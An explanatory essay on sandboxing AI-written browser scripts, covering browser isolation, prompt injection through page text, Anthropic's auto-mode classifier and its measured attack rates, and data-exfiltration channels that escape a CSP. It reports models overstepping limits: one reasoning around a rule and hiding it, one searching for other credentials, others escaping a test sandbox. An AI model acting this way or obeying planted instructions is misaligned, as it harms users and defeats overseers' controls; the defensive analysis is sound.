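# Running browser scripts written by AI: why trust moves from the code's author to the sandbox and its checks

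## What AI-written browser scripts are and what they can reach

A generated script is code that a language model writes for one request and a browser runs, usually before anyone has read it. It is written in JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. Someone might ask for a loan calculator, a news site without its pop-ups, or a table of figures from several open tabs. Seconds later the code is running on that person's computer, often alongside pages where they are logged in to their email, bank or employer's systems.

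The host is the software that starts the script, either a web page such as a chat service or a browser extension, which is a small program that users add to their browser. The host holds the privileges (the accounts, tabs and keys), and what the script can reach depends mostly on where the host runs it. The host may run it in a frame, as a small app or preview, or inside a page the user already has open. An extension may also run it as a workflow program that moves between several tabs.

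### The rules browsers already apply

Browsers ran code from strangers long before language models wrote any, and their main defence is to separate pages by origin, meaning the scheme, host name and port of a page's address. The http and https versions of the same shop therefore count as two origins. Broadly, a page may not read the data of a page from another origin, though the details vary between browser functions. *Same Origin Policy*, from the web standards body W3C, describes the common purpose as letting people visit sites they don't trust without those sites interfering with their sessions on honest ones. CS 161's *Same-Origin Policy* gives the example of a hostile site open in one tab and Gmail in another.

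The danger comes from how logins work. Once a user has signed in, the site hands the browser a cookie, a small token that the browser attaches to later requests. The reply to such a request comes out of the user's own session, private data included, and PortSwigger's *Same-origin policy (SOP)* points out that without the same-origin rule a malicious site could use this to read a visitor's email. (Sites can now mark their cookies so that browsers hold them back from many requests that start elsewhere. Requests from the site's own pages still carry them.)

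The same-origin policy has two large gaps for generated scripts. First, it restricts reading data from other origins far more than sending data to them. W3C explains that a ban on sending would also ban links, and so the web itself. Code that already has private data can therefore usually send it out. Second, the policy is based on the page's address, regardless of who wrote the code. A script running in a bank's page gets the same access as the bank's own code, whether a bank employee or a model wrote it.

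A frame is a page shown inside another page. When the two have different origins, neither can read the other's content, so they exchange data through postMessage, a browser function that sends messages from one window to another. The receiving code has to check messages before relying on them. Google's developer documentation page *Content scripts* shows a listener that discards messages from any window except its own before forwarding anything to the extension, and Duo's *message passing and security considerations in chrome extensions* advises developers to trust messages from a page as little as possible. This makes the exchange a trust boundary, a point where one side checks incoming data because it does not trust the other.

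Sites can also attach a Content Security Policy (CSP) to a page to restrict which code the page may run and which servers it may load from or contact.

### Three forms, and what each could reach without a sandbox

ChatGPT's HTML previews and Claude's Artifacts are familiar examples of small apps in a frame. The user describes a tool, and a working version appears beside the conversation. The developer Simon Willison (2026), in *59 posts tagged “sandboxing”*, describes these apps as running in a sandboxed frame. A sandbox is an environment that limits what the code inside it can read, change or contact. He has built something similar, Datasette Apps, for his own data tool. If the chat service put the code directly into its own page without a sandbox, the app would have the chat service's origin. It could read the conversation on the screen, the data the service keeps in the browser and any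 cookies that scripts can access. It could also send requests to the service under the user's login, which might let it fetch old conversations or change the account. Willison gives this as the reason for ChatGPT's tight sandbox. A loan calculator needs none of that access, so the host can remove nearly all of it without breaking the calculator.

A script injected into an open page is harder to contain, because it needs access to the page to do its job. Zechner (2025), in *Infinite Footguns*, describes an extension he wrote that puts a language model in the browser's side panel and lets it inject any JavaScript into the current page, to read it, change it or click its buttons. He used it to search Google and write up the findings. According to Zechner, such code can reach everything on the page, the site's local storage and IndexedDB (two places where sites keep data in the browser), and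 every cookie that the site has not marked as off limits to scripts. The script cannot read marked cookies, but the browser still attaches them to any request the script makes to that site, so the script can act as the user. Sending the collected data to a third party takes one more request, and Zechner notes that loading an image is enough.

Tweeks, a commercial extension, makes the same kind of script permanent. According to its co-founder jmadeano, in *Launch HN*, the user types a request, the extension captures the structure of the page, and a model plans the change and returns a script that runs again on each visit. The script can apply to one page, one site or every site. One launch demonstration collects details of people on LinkedIn and sends them to a server. A user may reasonably want this, but a script that steals data would also read from a logged-in page and send the result elsewhere.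 The browser can't distinguish the two because the difference is in what the user intended.

By default, Chrome runs injected scripts in an "isolated world", which keeps their variables separate from the page's. Oliver Dunk, who handles developer relations for Chrome's extensions, wrote on the project's forum that scripts in different worlds otherwise have much the same access to the document, and that the worlds are "definitely not intended" to make an untrusted extension safer to run on a page. According to Google's reference page *browser.userScripts*, Chrome also exempts its world for user-supplied scripts from the site's content security policy (CSP), though the extension can set its own policy for that world.

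The workflow program has the widest reach, because extensions are partly meant to work across sites. An extension asks for host permissions, which let it act on the pages of named sites or of all sites, and Duo explains that adding the cookie permission lets it read those sites' cookies too. If an extension ran a generated program among its own code, the program could read the content of every open tab on the permitted sites, read their cookies, send requests under each of those logins, and use any keys the extension stores, such as the one it uses to pay for the model. The same-origin rule would barely restrict it. Chrome's current rules for extensions, called Manifest V3, discourage this design. Google's *Improving security in Manifest V3* requires all of an extension's logic to be in its package, but still lets a sandboxed frame run code that arrives as text. A program in such a frame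 has to send the extension a request for anything it needs.

### Prompt injection

This reach matters more because the model may write code the user didn't ask for. The main reason is prompt injection, in which a model is given text in a page, message or file as data but follows it as an instruction. This can happen because models take in the user's request and the page's contents as one stream of text. Zechner gives the example of a page with invisible text that tells the model to copy out private data the next time the user visits a bank's website. In October 2025, he thought every leading model was vulnerable to this.

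Ordinary JavaScript doesn't follow instructions planted in the text it handles. A program that copies a customer's name into a table will copy any sentence it finds in the name field without acting on it. Planted instructions need a model to act on them, so they can work when the model reads a page before writing the script, or when a running script sends page text back to the model to decide what to do next. In both cases, the outsider who planted the text becomes a partial author of code that runs with the user's logins.

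### How people trusted user scripts before

Generated scripts are closely descended from user scripts, small programs that change other people's websites in the user's own browser. Greasemonkey, a Firefox extension, made user scripts popular, and its developers set up userscripts.org as a public site for sharing them. Each script there had a named author, comments, ratings and an install count. Everyone who installed it got the same code, in a single file that anyone who knew JavaScript could read. During installation, Greasemonkey warned users that scripts could violate their security and privacy and that they should install scripts only from trusted sources.

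Van Acker, Nikiforakis and colleagues (2014), in *Monkey-in-the-browser*, tested how well this worked. They collected 86,358 scripts from the market, together with install counts and the community's "harmful" flags. Of the 626 scripts that users had flagged, the researchers read the 592 with at least as many votes for "harmful" as against, and found nothing malicious in 466 of them (78.7%). Of the 126 malicious scripts, 70 stole login details, 25 loaded a third party's code into the page, 22 redirected the user to another site and 9 misbehaved in some other way. These figures measure only false alarms. The researchers did not search the unflagged scripts for malware, so it is unknown how many malicious scripts users missed.

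Their findings about benign scripts apply more directly to code that a model writes without malicious intent. An automated scan found 1,736 scripts, about 2%, that took text from a page or its address and put it back as live markup or code. This flaw, DOM-based cross-site scripting, lets an attacker run code on the site. The scan caught only the most direct form, so the true number was higher. In addition, 51,913 scripts (60.1%) had such loose rules about where to run that an attacker could make them run on a site their authors never intended. Fifty-eight scripts had both weaknesses and also exposed Greasemonkey's privileged functions, which the same-origin rule does not restrict. An attacker could use any of these 58 to take the user's data from all sites. The researchers built a working attack on one that had 1.2 million installations.

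A script's popularity did not show that it was safe. The most downloaded script on the market had the loose rules, and the fourth most popular, with almost 40 million installations, had the scripting flaw. So the old supports for trust were weak even when all of them were present. But they did make the study possible, because everyone ran the same code and five researchers could collect it, find the flaws and start telling the people concerned.

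Chrome's extension store later relied on its own reviewers to read the code. Google's *Additional Requirements for Manifest V3* says that reviewers must easily be able to discern everything an extension does from the code its developer submits. According to a reply in the Chromium forum thread *Serious Issues with MV3 Restrictions*, code from remote sources was banned because extensions had been using it to bypass the review. User scripts are an exception, which the user must turn on. Lulejian (2025), in *Enabling chrome.userScripts in Chrome Extensions is changing*, announced a separate switch for each extension, off by default for newly installed ones. Before that, a user who turned on developer mode in effect approved every later extension that asked for permission to run user scripts. The text beside the switch, reproduced in Windows Report's *Chrome soon lets you enable or disable User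 Scripts Per Extension*, warns of code that "has not been reviewed by Google". But the user decides only once per extension, so if the extension contains a model, that decision covers every script the model later writes.

### What disappears when each request gets its own code

A script that a model has just written has no marketplace listing, no ratings and no earlier users who could warn of problems. It also has no named author in the usual sense. The company behind the model has a reputation, but it reflects the model in general and is little guide to whether a particular script is safe. Because each user may have a different script, nobody can collect the scripts and study them as Van Acker and colleagues did. The only remaining check is for the user to read the code, but most people who ask a model for a script do so because they can't write one or would rather not.

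Tweeks falls in between. Its scripts don't change after the model writes them, and Tweeks says that published scripts include their code so that anyone can review it before installing. The company reports more than 4,000 public scripts and more than 25,000 users. Scripts stay private unless their owner shares them, so only the owner can review a private script.

A careless line in an AI-written script exposes only one person, while the same line in a popular user script exposed over a million. I would not make much of this difference, because text injected into a busy page can reach every model that reads it, which again puts many people at risk.

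### Why people want such scripts all the same

People wanted to adapt software to their own needs before the current models existed. In June 2025 the research group Ink & Switch published a manifesto for software that its users can reshape. In *Malleable software*, Willison highlighted its comparison with a guitar maker, who arranges the workshop to suit the work and makes new tools when the old ones won't do. Tweeks came from a similar complaint by jmadeano, who had worked on recommendations at Pinterest and argues that a site tuned for the average user is not tuned for any particular one.

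Jeremy Morrell makes an engineering case for user-written extensions in *Extensible Software in the age of LLMs*, an August 2026 essay that Willison (2026) quotes. Morrell argues that language models make extensions far easier to write, while "modern sandbox primitives lower the deployment cost and provide good security boundaries". A developer can then build a solid core, take responsibility for it, and let users have a model add whatever is missing. It is hard to dispute by now that models make extensions easier to write, but the argument depends mostly on the security boundaries. Those are much easier to trust for a calculator in a frame than for a script that must read a logged-in page.

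### An example: ten orders and a spreadsheet

Suppose a shop owner has ten order pages open in separate tabs on her shop's admin site, where she is logged in. She asks an extension with a built-in model for a script that reads the pages and appends each customer's name and total to one spreadsheet, which is on a different site under a different login. On the seventh page, the customer has used the delivery-note box to write instructions for AI models to collect the customers' home addresses as well, and to send a copy of everything to a server the shop owner has never heard of.

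The script has to read pages behind one login and write to an account behind another, so a sandbox that blocked both would also block the task. The note has no effect if the model writes the script without seeing the seventh page. But a model will often look at a page first to find where the total appears, and that page may be the seventh.

Something has to stand between the delivery note and the addresses. There are five places to put the trust:

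- the model that writes the script, along with whoever or whatever reviews its code;
- the browser's isolation, which can shut the script in a frame away from the shop's pages;
- a restricted form of JavaScript, in which the script has only the functions that the host hands to it;
- a check outside the sandbox, where the host examines each call before it reads a page or writes a row;
- the shop owner herself, who can approve or refuse what the script is about to do.

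## The case for trusting the author: training, review and classifiers

If the model had ignored the instructions in the delivery note, the shop owner's script would have copied ten names and ten totals and done nothing else. The most direct remedy is therefore to improve the model that writes the script. Companies train their models to refuse requests for harmful code and to treat the text of a page as information, not instructions. A second model or a scanner can also check each script before it runs. This approach is good enough for its supporters if a well-trained model with an automatic reviewer rarely fails and gets in the user's way less than the alternatives do.

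The second half of that claim is partly right, because every sandbox limits what a script can do. A script without network access can't look up an exchange rate, and one shut out of the shop's admin pages can't do the shop owner's job. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, writes in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that sandboxing is safe but needs a lot of upkeep. Someone has to configure it for each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation.

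### Auto mode

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands and editing files on its own. It works on a programmer's computer rather than inside a web page, but it raises the same problem as a generated script, because code that nobody has read runs with somebody's privileges. In auto mode, a classifier (a second model) decides which actions to block and which to run without asking the user.

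The agent can read and search files without going through the classifier, and it can also edit files in the project folder, where the user can review the changes afterwards. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier, which first answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it blocks an action, it checks it again with step-by-step reasoning, which clears most of the false alarms. When the agent writes a program and then runs it, the classifier has to judge the program as well as the command that starts it, because the command alone looks harmless.

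The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic strips out the agent's explanations so that they can't persuade the classifier to allow an action. It also strips out the contents of pages and files, because these can contain planted instructions. (A separate filter scans those contents before the agent reads them and attaches a warning to anything that looks like an attempt to take over the agent.) The classifier checks whether the user authorised the action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" (parallel versions of a program's code) does not authorise deleting a batch of them. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

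Anthropic tested the launch version on three sets of actions. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from the company's own staff. It let through 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data out, and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. That last figure represents only about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The quick first pass on its own missed 1.8% of the artificial attempts and 6.6% of the real cases, but it also blocked 8.5% of the staff's ordinary actions. Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for fewer interruptions. A reviewer can therefore reduce usefulness, and its makers have to decide how much safety to give up to regain some of it.

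Later results look better. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier blocked 89% of dangerous commands in a test, while paid testers caught 13.6%. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier for two weeks. The classifier missed 12% of attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards. Another outside firm, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Anthropic's Cat Wu had already told Willison that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". The company began making auto mode the default for most subscribers on 14 August 2026.

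The 720 failed attacks are the most impressive of these figures, but they only show how the newer models cope with attacks written for another target, because Trajectory Labs had optimised them against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. An attacker who can practise on the current model should do better. Even if the 720 attempts were independent, which ten repeats of 72 scenarios are not, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate as high as about 0.4%. The classifier may also have contributed little. With all permission checks switched off, the attacks still succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the models' training was already stopping nearly all of them.

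Less than two weeks after the default changed, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Code in auto mode to run an attacker's code in up to 80% of his attempts, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. Crosley points out in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the samples were small, with three successes in five runs in the main case. Willison (2026) agrees with Rehberger that an agent that attackers might target should run in a sandbox. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

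### Injection rates in the browser

Browser agents read pages that anyone can write, so their attack success rates are more relevant to generated scripts. Anthropic publishes these rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. In one test, VentureBeat reports, Anthropic had professional red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) target the model in 129 web environments kept out of its training. Without added safeguards, the attacks had a 31.5% success rate against Claude Opus 4.8 with extended thinking. Anthropic reports 3.70% for Opus 4.8's successor, Opus 5, and 0.93% for Sonnet 5.

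The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives an even better figure for Opus 5, zero across the 129 scenarios. That must be the result with Anthropic's safeguards in place, since the model alone did not reach zero. In an earlier test, an automated attacker adapted its attacks and had 100 attempts in each environment. Anthropic found that 8.0% of attacks worked against Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% worked with improved safeguards. The two tests used different attackers, so their rates don't form a single trend.

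The fall from 31.5% to 3.70% took only one model generation, but progress has been uneven across models. Mythos 5, which Anthropic released shortly before Opus 5, still had a failure rate of 29.7% in the same test. A model can also improve in one kind of caution but not in another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 shows that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every reported prompt injection test. But when it worked as an agent without the finished products' safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Anyone who relies on the author therefore has to check again with each new release.

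### Four ways an author fails

Authors fail for different reasons, which a single failure rate doesn't show, and reading the code helps with some of these failures much more than with others.

The most ordinary reason is an honest mistake. For its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report*, Veracode, a company that sells code scanners, gave more than 100 models 80 programming tasks in Java, JavaScript, Python and C#. Veracode's own scanner found a security flaw in 45% of the samples. In tasks where cross-site scripting was possible, the kind of flaw that Van Acker and colleagues found in popular user scripts, 86% of the samples had it. Veracode chose tasks in which a known flaw was possible, so 45% is not the share of all AI-written code that is unsafe, and the models are now more than a year old.

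Reading the code works well against flaws of this type because they follow recognisable patterns, such as inserting text from a page directly back into it as markup. Review is much weaker when the code is sound but does the wrong task. If the shop's pages show totals before and after discount, a script that copies the wrong one contains nothing suspicious. The reader would have to know the pages and which total the shop owner meant to notice the mistake.

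Injected instructions leave a trace in the code only if the model reads them before it writes the script. If it reads the seventh order page first, the planted instruction has to become code, and the unknown server's address will probably appear in it. A reviewer that knows the request but has not read the page has a good chance of spotting that address, which is one advantage of keeping page contents away from the classifier. The demand for home addresses is harder to catch, because the script would only copy one more field from a page it is already reading, and many models add such helpful extras unprompted. If the script sends page text back to a model while it runs, the instruction arrives after the review, so the reviewed code contains no trace of it.

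Training reduces the number of successful injections but has not removed their cause. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) calls this cause a "fundamental limitation" of language models. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has admitted the problem may never be fully solved.

Reviewing a script before it runs misses any code it imports at run time, because that code has not been loaded yet. A generated script may load a charting library from a public server with one line. The reviewer can read the line and judge the address, but even if the model wrote its own part perfectly, the server can send different code tomorrow or to a different user. The browser can compare some downloaded files with a cryptographic fingerprint and refuse any that have changed, which ties the script to one version of the library. Someone still has to review that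 version, and libraries often run to many thousands of lines. A host can also forbid imports and supply a few libraries itself, but it must then reject scripts that need others.

The remaining possibility is that a model pursues an aim the user did not set. Mostly this happens because the model goes too far in trying to complete the user's task. Anthropic says its incident log includes an agent that met a login error and began searching the computer for other credentials to use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes another case, in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. The company reports that this case and the related ones it has found had minimal real-world impact.

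In some cases, the model broke a rule it had read. During internal use, Opus 5 had clear instructions not to fetch web pages through the command line. It mentioned the rule in its reasoning, argued that it could not apply, fetched a page and did not tell the user. Anthropic found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored.

A model with a settled goal of its own would be more serious, but Anthropic wrote when it launched auto mode that it did not see this in practice. It has since become a little less sure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", and cites incidents during cybersecurity tests. The newest results are more reassuring. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting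 and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

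A reviewer that judges a model's actions instead of its explanations can catch a step the user never asked for without knowing the model's motives. This helps less when the unwanted step looks like part of the job, and a capable model trying to get something past a reviewer would write that kind of code. When the reviewer is a model related to the one that wrote the code, as in auto mode, the two may well share blind spots.

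### What a program's text can show

Better reviewers will not close all these gaps, because part of the difficulty is mathematical. Suppose a perfect checker could determine whether any given program will ever send data out. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, sends data if the result is "no", and sends nothing if the result is "yes". The checker would be wrong about this program either way, so a perfect checker can't exist. Alan Turing used this kind of argument in 1936 to show that no program can determine, for every program, whether it ever stops. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every question about what a program computes, except those that have the same answer for all programs.

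Turing's and Rice's results rule out only a procedure that is right about every program. Most generated scripts are short and ordinary, so a scanner may still judge many of them correctly. A scanner can also return "can't tell", and a host can refuse any script that gets that result, though it will then refuse some harmless scripts too. In JavaScript it will refuse many, because a script can assemble a function's name from pieces of text while it runs, or turn text into new code, and a scanner that searches for the name of a network function will then miss it.

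Within those limits, scanners can list the addresses written out in a script, find imports and the usual ways of turning text into code, and trace simple cases where page text ends up in the page's markup. They can also confirm that a script is identical to one already reviewed. If the host accepts only a smaller language without the troublesome features, a scanner can prove that a script does not use them. It still can't determine what the pages will contain when the script runs.

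### Small failure rates over many runs

*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports that a single attempt against Opus 5 succeeds 0.2% of the time on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. If planted instructions succeed at that rate in practice, the expected number of failures over 1,000 runs that meet one is 1,000 × 0.002 = 2, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.998^1000, or about 86%. A service that runs a million scripts a day, of which one in a thousand reads a booby-trapped page, should therefore expect two successful attacks a day, or about 730 a year, even though the model resists 99.8% of attempts.

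This calculation assumes that every run has the same independent chance of going wrong, which suits honest mistakes better than attacks. An attacker can try again, change the wording and keep whatever works. Schneier's figures show the effect of repeated attempts on Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and VentureBeat give older figures for Opus 4.5 and for Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen. The last column of the table gives the calculated success rate for repeated attempts, assuming each has the same independent chance as the first.

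| Model | Success on one attempt | Success within several attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% (15 attempts) | 3.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% (15 attempts) | 7.2% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% (10 attempts) | 38.2% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% (100 attempts) | 99.2% |
| Opus 4.6, through the screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% (200 attempts) | nearly 100% |

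Retrying raises the attack success rate for Opus 5 about tenfold, less than it would if the attempts were independent. This is probably because almost every attack fails in some situations, while in others one succeeds quickly. An average over all situations describes neither kind. It also matters little to an attacker, who can practise on a private account, find a wording that works in one situation, and put it on a page that thousands of people open. For those people, the attack may succeed far more often than the published average of 0.2%.

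### Mistakes that a sandbox permits

People who favour training and review can fairly reply that a sandbox also misses some errors. Even in a flawless sandbox, with permission only to read the ten order pages and add rows to the one spreadsheet, the shop owner's script could copy the wrong total or add every row twice. Neither error would exceed the script's permissions, because the sandbox limits what the script can reach and doesn't check whether the rows are correct.

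Auto mode has caught mistakes of this kind. In one case that Anthropic describes, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. The classifier detected the mismatch. A sandbox that allowed Claude to set up access at all would probably have allowed the wrong role too. The classifier still misses some dangerous actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as consent.

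Author quality is therefore useful as one layer of protection, and may be the most useful one against honest mistakes. Relying on it alone is unwise, because an attacker needs only one wording that works and nobody can read code that has not arrived yet. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its documentation for managed agents, warns that the model's behaviour is not a security control and advises customers to limit network access to the destinations a task needs.

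## The case for relying on the browser's isolation

A host that can't count on the model can treat any script as potentially hostile and run it where it can do little damage. Paul Kinlan, who works with web developers for Google, argued in January 2026 that nearly every computer already has a place to do this, the browser. Browser makers have spent about thirty years learning to run "incredibly hostile, untrusted code from anywhere on the web", and a browser starts that code as soon as someone taps a link. Willison's *the browser is the sandbox* quotes this passage from Kinlan's notes. On this view, a model's script is like any other untrusted code, so the protection should be the same whether the model wrote good code, made a mistake or followed a planted instruction.

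### Co-do

Kinlan built a demonstration called Co-do to test the limits of the idea. It imitates Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for working with the files on someone's computer. Cowork runs in a virtual machine (a complete simulated computer), while Co-do runs in a browser tab. The user picks a folder, chooses a model provider, enters a key for that provider's service and then types requests. In Willison's screenshot, someone asks for the three most recently edited files in a folder of blog drafts.

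Co-do has separate layers of protection for files, network access and running code. For files, it uses a browser function that gives a page access only to the folder the user picked. As far as Willison can tell, only Chrome has this function. An alternative that also works in Firefox and Safari lets the page read a folder but not change it. Write access is riskier because a faulty script could still ruin every file in the chosen folder.

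Co-do combines a CSP with sandboxed frames so that network requests go only to approved addresses. It runs code as WebAssembly inside web workers. WebAssembly is a compact program format whose programs can use only their own block of memory and the functions the page supplies. A web worker is a background thread that can't access the page's document.

The screen also shows a notice that Co-do sends file contents to the chosen model provider. The three layers restrict the code, but the application itself still has to send the user's files to another company so the model can work on them.

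### The sandboxed frame

For a small app such as the loan calculator, the central tool is the `sandbox` attribute, a setting that the host puts on a frame. WHATWG's *The iframe element*, part of the standard that defines HTML, sets out how it works. With the bare attribute, the browser turns off scripts, forms, pop-up windows and several other functions in the frame, and gives the page inside an opaque origin, one that matches no other. The host can then restore individual permissions by name:

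- `allow-scripts` lets JavaScript run, so every generated script needs it.
- `allow-forms` and `allow-downloads` let the page submit forms and save files.
- `allow-popups` lets it open new windows. These keep the sandbox's restrictions unless the host adds a further permission that lifts them.
- `allow-top-navigation` lets it replace the whole tab with another page, which could be a false login screen. A milder version works only just after the user has clicked or typed something.
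- `allow-same-origin` gives the page its real origin back.

The calculator needs only the first. With that alone, the browser gives the frame an opaque origin, which it treats as different from every site's, including that of the host that created the frame. The script therefore can't read the host's data. It also can't store anything under an origin of its own, so the last loan is lost when the user closes the calculator. The opaque origin also disables the browser's simple message boxes, so if the model uses one to show the monthly payment, the app will seem broken.

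Giving a frame both `allow-scripts` and `allow-same-origin` can undo the sandbox. If the framed page comes from the host's origin, its scripts can reach the surrounding page, remove the `sandbox` attribute and reload the frame without restrictions. Using both is much safer when the framed page comes from a different origin, because the same-origin policy stops its scripts from accessing the host page. WHATWG gives the example of a map from another site, which needs its real origin to connect to its server.

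WHATWG also advises hosts to keep potentially hostile files on a separate domain, because an attacker might persuade someone to open such a file directly, outside the frame, where the `sandbox` attribute has no effect. A host can avoid creating an address for the file by putting the page's text in the frame's `srcdoc` attribute. This suits generated scripts well, since the host already receives the code as text.

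### Closing the network

Neither the `sandbox` attribute nor the same-origin rule stops a script from sending data to other servers. The host therefore also needs a CSP, which can block all loading by default and then allow only the code in the page and perhaps one or two addresses.

A server usually sets a CSP in a header, a line of information sent with the page. A page passed in as text has no server to send one. While building his own version of Claude's Artifacts, Willison found that a host can instead put the policy in a tag at the top of the frame's contents, and that the browser keeps enforcing it even if later scripts try to tamper with the tag. The tag has to come first because the browser doesn't apply the policy to anything that has already run or loaded.

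Even a strict CSP leaves some ways for data to get out. WHATWG's rules let a sandboxed frame navigate itself to a new page, and that page's address can contain data. The frame's own CSP controls what the current page loads but has no general rule about where the frame can navigate next. The surrounding page has to prevent this with a rule in its own CSP that limits which addresses its frames may show. Kinlan's notes include a related technique that puts one frame inside another so the host can apply network rules to the inner one.

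WebRTC, the browser technology behind video calls, makes direct connections that the ordinary CSP rules for requests don't reliably cover. Browsers may also look up a server's name before they connect to it, and the name can hold a little data. A host that wants to promise "no network" should test these channels in every browser it supports. Willison's biggest complaint about sandboxed frames is that there is so little documentation of how they behave across browsers.

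A CSP has no effect on messages between the frame and the host, and it doesn't check what the script sends to an address the host has allowed. If the host inserts a message from the frame into its own page as markup, the script can escape the frame. Willison describes a flaw in ChatGPT's HTML previews that began with such a message.

### Two frames in ChatGPT apps and MCP Apps

Large chat services protect their own pages with a strict CSP that lists the domains from which frames may come. That list can't include every app someone might write in the future, and removing the policy would leave the whole service exposed. Ruben Casas met this problem at Postman, which makes tools for testing web services, and worked out a solution with the developers of MCP-UI, an early project for showing apps inside chat services. In *I Reverse Engineered ChatGPT Apps Iframe Sandbox*, he reports that he later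 found much the same design in ChatGPT.

The design uses two frames. The host allows one extra domain in its policy and loads a small fixed page, called the sandbox proxy, from that domain. Once the proxy reports that it is ready, the host sends it the app's HTML and a description of the servers the app needs. The proxy creates a second frame inside itself, writes the HTML into it, and then relays messages between the app and the host. This keeps the host's policy tight and lets each app have a policy that suits it.

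MCP Apps has since turned this arrangement into a standard. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open protocol that connects AI applications to outside tools and data, and the MCP Apps extension lets those tools supply an interactive screen as well as text. A tool for managing permissions, for example, can show its controls within the chat. Model Context Protocol (2025) announced the proposal in November 2025 as joint work by maintainers at OpenAI and Anthropic and the creators of MCP-UI. The proposal requires the sandboxed frame and a fixed format for messages between the app and the host, which the host can log.

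According to Casas, the specification requires the host and the proxy to have different origins, and it gives the proxy both `allow-scripts` and `allow-same-origin`. That combination is risky, so the different origins are essential. It also means that the inner frame adds less protection than the name "double iframe" suggests, because a page can normally write into a frame in this way only if the two share an origin, and then the app can reach the proxy too. The barrier between the proxy and the host protects the user's chats.

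The app's developer declares in advance which servers the app needs, with separate lists for requests, for loaded files such as scripts and images, and for nested frames. The host turns these lists into a CSP, and an empty list produces a restrictive policy. Model Context Protocol's *CSP & CORS* adds that the server being contacted may also limit access, using a system called CORS to specify which origins may read its replies. A currency converter can therefore be allowed to contact an exchange-rate service and still fail because the service doesn't share its replies with unknown origins.

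When an app has a known developer, a reviewer can check the declaration and hold the developer to it. A generated script has no such developer. If the model writes both the script and the list of servers, an instruction planted in a page can influence both, and the unknown server from the delivery note would appear on the list. The host can still use the same mechanism, but it has to take the list from its own settings or from the user.

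### Stopping code that never finishes

Models sometimes write loops that never end. If a browser runs the frame and the host page on the same thread, such a loop freezes both, including any timer the host set to stop it. A web worker avoids this because it runs on its own thread. But a worker alone is a poor sandbox, since it normally shares the origin of the page that started it and can send requests under that origin.

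llama.cpp, a popular open-source program for running language models on one's own computer, combines the two. Its browser interface gained an optional tool called `run_javascript` in about June 2026, which lets the model run code in the middle of a conversation. As llama.cpp's *ui* describes the change, the code runs in a worker, the worker runs in a sandboxed frame with an opaque origin, and neither can reach the interface or the functions behind it. The page collects the printed output, any errors and the final result, and passes them to the model. When the time limit expires, the page deletes the frame, which ends the worker whatever it is doing.

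Deleting the frame is better than signaling the script to stop, because it works even if the script doesn't respond. However, it can't take back a request the script has already sent. The script's output also needs care, because it goes to the model and may contain a planted instruction. The developers left the tool off by default and put the switch in the developer settings.

### Sandboxed pages in extensions

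Because extensions hold many privileges, Chrome's default policy for their pages forbids `eval`, the JavaScript function that runs text as code. Under that policy, an extension page can't use `eval` to run a script it receives as text from a model.

Chrome makes an exception for sandboxed pages, where code may use `eval` freely. The developer names a file in the extension's manifest, which lists the extension's parts and permissions, and Chrome loads that file with its own origin and without any of the extension functions. Chrome for Developers' *Use eval() in sandboxed iframes* treats `eval` as acceptable there because the code has no access to the extension's data or APIs, so it can't read the extension's storage or open tabs.

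That phrase holds only while the extension sends no data into the sandbox. The default policy in Chrome for Developers' *Manifest* restricts where scripts and frames may come from but does not limit ordinary requests, so code that receives customers' names could send them to any server unless the extension's developer has written a tighter policy. Chrome still requires every such policy to keep the sandbox and leave out `allow-same-origin`.

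Google wrote its guide for small, trusted page-template libraries that use `eval`. The guide says an extension can insert the returned HTML into its own pages without much risk, because the developer trusts what the sandbox produced. This advice is wrong for a generated script. The extension has to treat the result as untrusted, for example by displaying it as plain text, or isolating the script will achieve very little.

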